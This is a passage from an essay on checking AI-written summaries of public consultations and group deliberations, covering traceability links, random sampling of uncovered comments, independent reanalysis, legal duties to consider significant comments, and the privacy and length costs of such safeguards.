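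In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects to the whole design, arguing that it overvalues agreement, keeps people apart in private exchanges with a machine, and reduces their role to producing and rating opinions. Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a group can endorse a statement that describes its disagreement fairly. That is true, but the system rewards statements that people endorse, and both sides of a bitter dispute may dislike a sentence describing it.

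Several of the same researchers discuss what would have to change before governments could use the system widely. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) accept that statements for very large groups might be bland, and that people would struggle to check a statement based on 1,000 opinions. They also warn that the model may misread people who write in non-standard English. One remedy would be to show participants the model's prediction of how they would vote and let them correct it.

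One proposal for large groups is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the tables in stages. This produces a summary of summaries, with the same danger for scattered minorities. If 3% of people raise the pump, about three quarters of them will be the only one at their table to do so. But each of them can read their table's draft and complain if the pump is missing, which people can't do when their comments are summarised in batches.

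Consultations could use the same idea without the machine. A department could publish a draft summary for two weeks and ask respondents whether it includes their point. Organised groups with staff to read drafts are the most likely to reply, so the department would also have to invite a random sample of respondents. The hospital could not do that with an anonymous staff survey, but it could post the draft where all staff can see it.

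### Links in both directions

Most proposals for trustworthy summaries involve linking each claim to the responses behind it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes a system in which every draft must link its phrases to the comments that support them. Each draft must also represent the main groups, include at least one minority criticism, and have a line listing the remaining conflicts. The system built for the Digital Fairness Act consultation shows that links to the original responses are feasible.

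A link of this kind lets a reader catch an invented or exaggerated claim, but not an omission, because a missing sentence has no link to follow. Readers can catch omissions only if each response also has a link to the summary sentence that covers it, or a label if none does. De and colleagues built something similar into their platform, which shows moderators how closely each participant's question resembles each question on the list.

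Links from the responses to the summary would make human checking far more efficient. Suppose the software marks 850 of the 1,000 comments as covered by the hospital's one-page summary, and all 30 comments about the pump are among the other 150. Someone who reads 20 of those 150 at random has a 99% chance of seeing at least one comment about the pump, compared with 46% if the 20 are drawn from all 1,000, and needs an hour at most.

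The check fails if the software wrongly counts a sentence about "equipment" as covering the pump, so the reader should also look at a few comments assigned to each of the vaguest sentences.

### Publication and a second analysis

Publishing the responses and the prompts lets people with other interests do their own checks, as critics of Canada's consultation did with only the responses. Publication takes a department little work once it has removed personal details.

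A department can also pay an independent analyst to repeat the analysis before it publishes anything. The second analyst should draw up a new list of themes, so that the first list doesn't influence their reading. Using a different language model isn't enough, since several models can overlook the same point.

A model can still help people find flaws in a summary. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2022 study by William Saunders and others, in which people found more flaws in summaries when an AI model pointed out possible problems. An analyst could give a model the summary and the comments it leaves out, and ask which omission would matter most to a patient, a taxpayer or someone who opposes the policy. A person would then check the model's suggestions, so a false alarm would take only a few minutes to dismiss.

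The Consultation Institute's *AI in Public Consultation* recommends short notes on method that explain what software and staff each did, and a statement on how the analysis kept minority views. The institute sells quality checks on consultations, so it has an interest in recommending more of them. Still, such a note might take an afternoon to write, and the Canadian and British departments in the earlier cases could have used one to answer many of their critics' questions.

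### Points that the law protects

The law sometimes requires decision makers to consider a point regardless of how many people make it. In the United States, an agency that proposes a rule must consider and respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). An appeals court explained in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977) that a significant comment raises a relevant point that would require a change to the rule if the agency accepted it. One person's comment can therefore require a response, while a slogan may not, even if the agency receives 10,000 copies of it.

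In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal plan to reduce ozone pollution across 23 states. The court found that the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to people who asked whether the plan would still make sense if some of the states dropped out. An agency that relied on theme counts could easily overlook such a question, since it may be one paragraph in a long technical submission.

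British public bodies have a looser duty. They must conscientiously take the results of a consultation into account, a principle from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. The UK Supreme Court endorsed it in *Moseley v Haringey* (2014). Public bodies generally don't have to answer every point in writing, so respondents find it harder to tell whether anyone considered their points.

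Courts have also dealt with summaries that omitted important facts. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian minister had approved a land grant after reading a departmental brief that omitted a mining company's submissions about the location of a uranium deposit. The High Court of Australia accepted that ministers have to rely on summaries. But it held that a minister who doesn't learn of an important fact because the summary omits it has failed to consider that fact, and it found the decision invalid. The English Court of Appeal drew on this reasoning in 2005.

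None of these cases involved AI, but the principle doesn't depend on who wrote the summary. A court would probably care more about whether the decision maker learned of the point that mattered than about whether software sorted the responses. It's less clear how a department would prove this, and the Consultation Institute lists as an open question what audit standards would convince a court that a body using AI had considered the responses properly.

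These duties help people who respond to governments. The hospital's nurses can't rely on them, because an employer generally has no duty to answer the comments in a staff survey. Other laws, such as those on workplace and patient safety, may require the hospital to act once it knows about a dangerous pump.

### What the safeguards cost

Traceability and publication can expose the people they are meant to protect. If only four technicians maintain the hospital's pumps, a link from "maintenance is running late" to the original comment may reveal who wrote it, even without a name. The hospital could let an independent reviewer follow the links in confidence and show the board only how many comments support each sentence.

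Hiding the author also has drawbacks. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior who disagreed with them. When an AI reworded the junior's objections and passed them on anonymously, the juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine. Juniors did better when the AI made its own counterarguments, which made them feel less alone. A board might likewise dismiss an AI's sentence about the pump but take a nurse's own words seriously, if the hospital can quote them without identifying her.

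Guarantees based on numbers also reward anyone who can generate many responses. If the vaping consultation had promised a place on a ten-statement page to any group with a tenth of the responses, a campaign could have secured a place with about 3,100 invented comments. Reporting campaign responses separately reduces the problem when the campaign is obvious. When it isn't, the guarantee depends on how well screening detects invented responses.

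A requirement to include at least one minority view has a different weakness. Somebody still has to pick the view, and a commissioner could choose the weakest objection and leave out the strongest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* tries to prevent this by scoring each small group on its rarity, its distinctiveness and how important participants say its point is. But participants can exaggerate, and rarity doesn't indicate whether a point is true. Printing the number of supporters next to each view at least stops readers from overestimating its support.

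Every safeguard also makes the report longer. A minister won't read every item on lists as long as CAT's golden insights, but the Consultation Institute warns against hiding minority views in an appendix.

It may be better to send rare points to someone who can act on them. The equipment manager could read all 30 comments about the pump in less than two hours. The board's page would then need only one line on how many such points staff raised and what happened to them. The hospital would have to send complaints about a manager to someone else.
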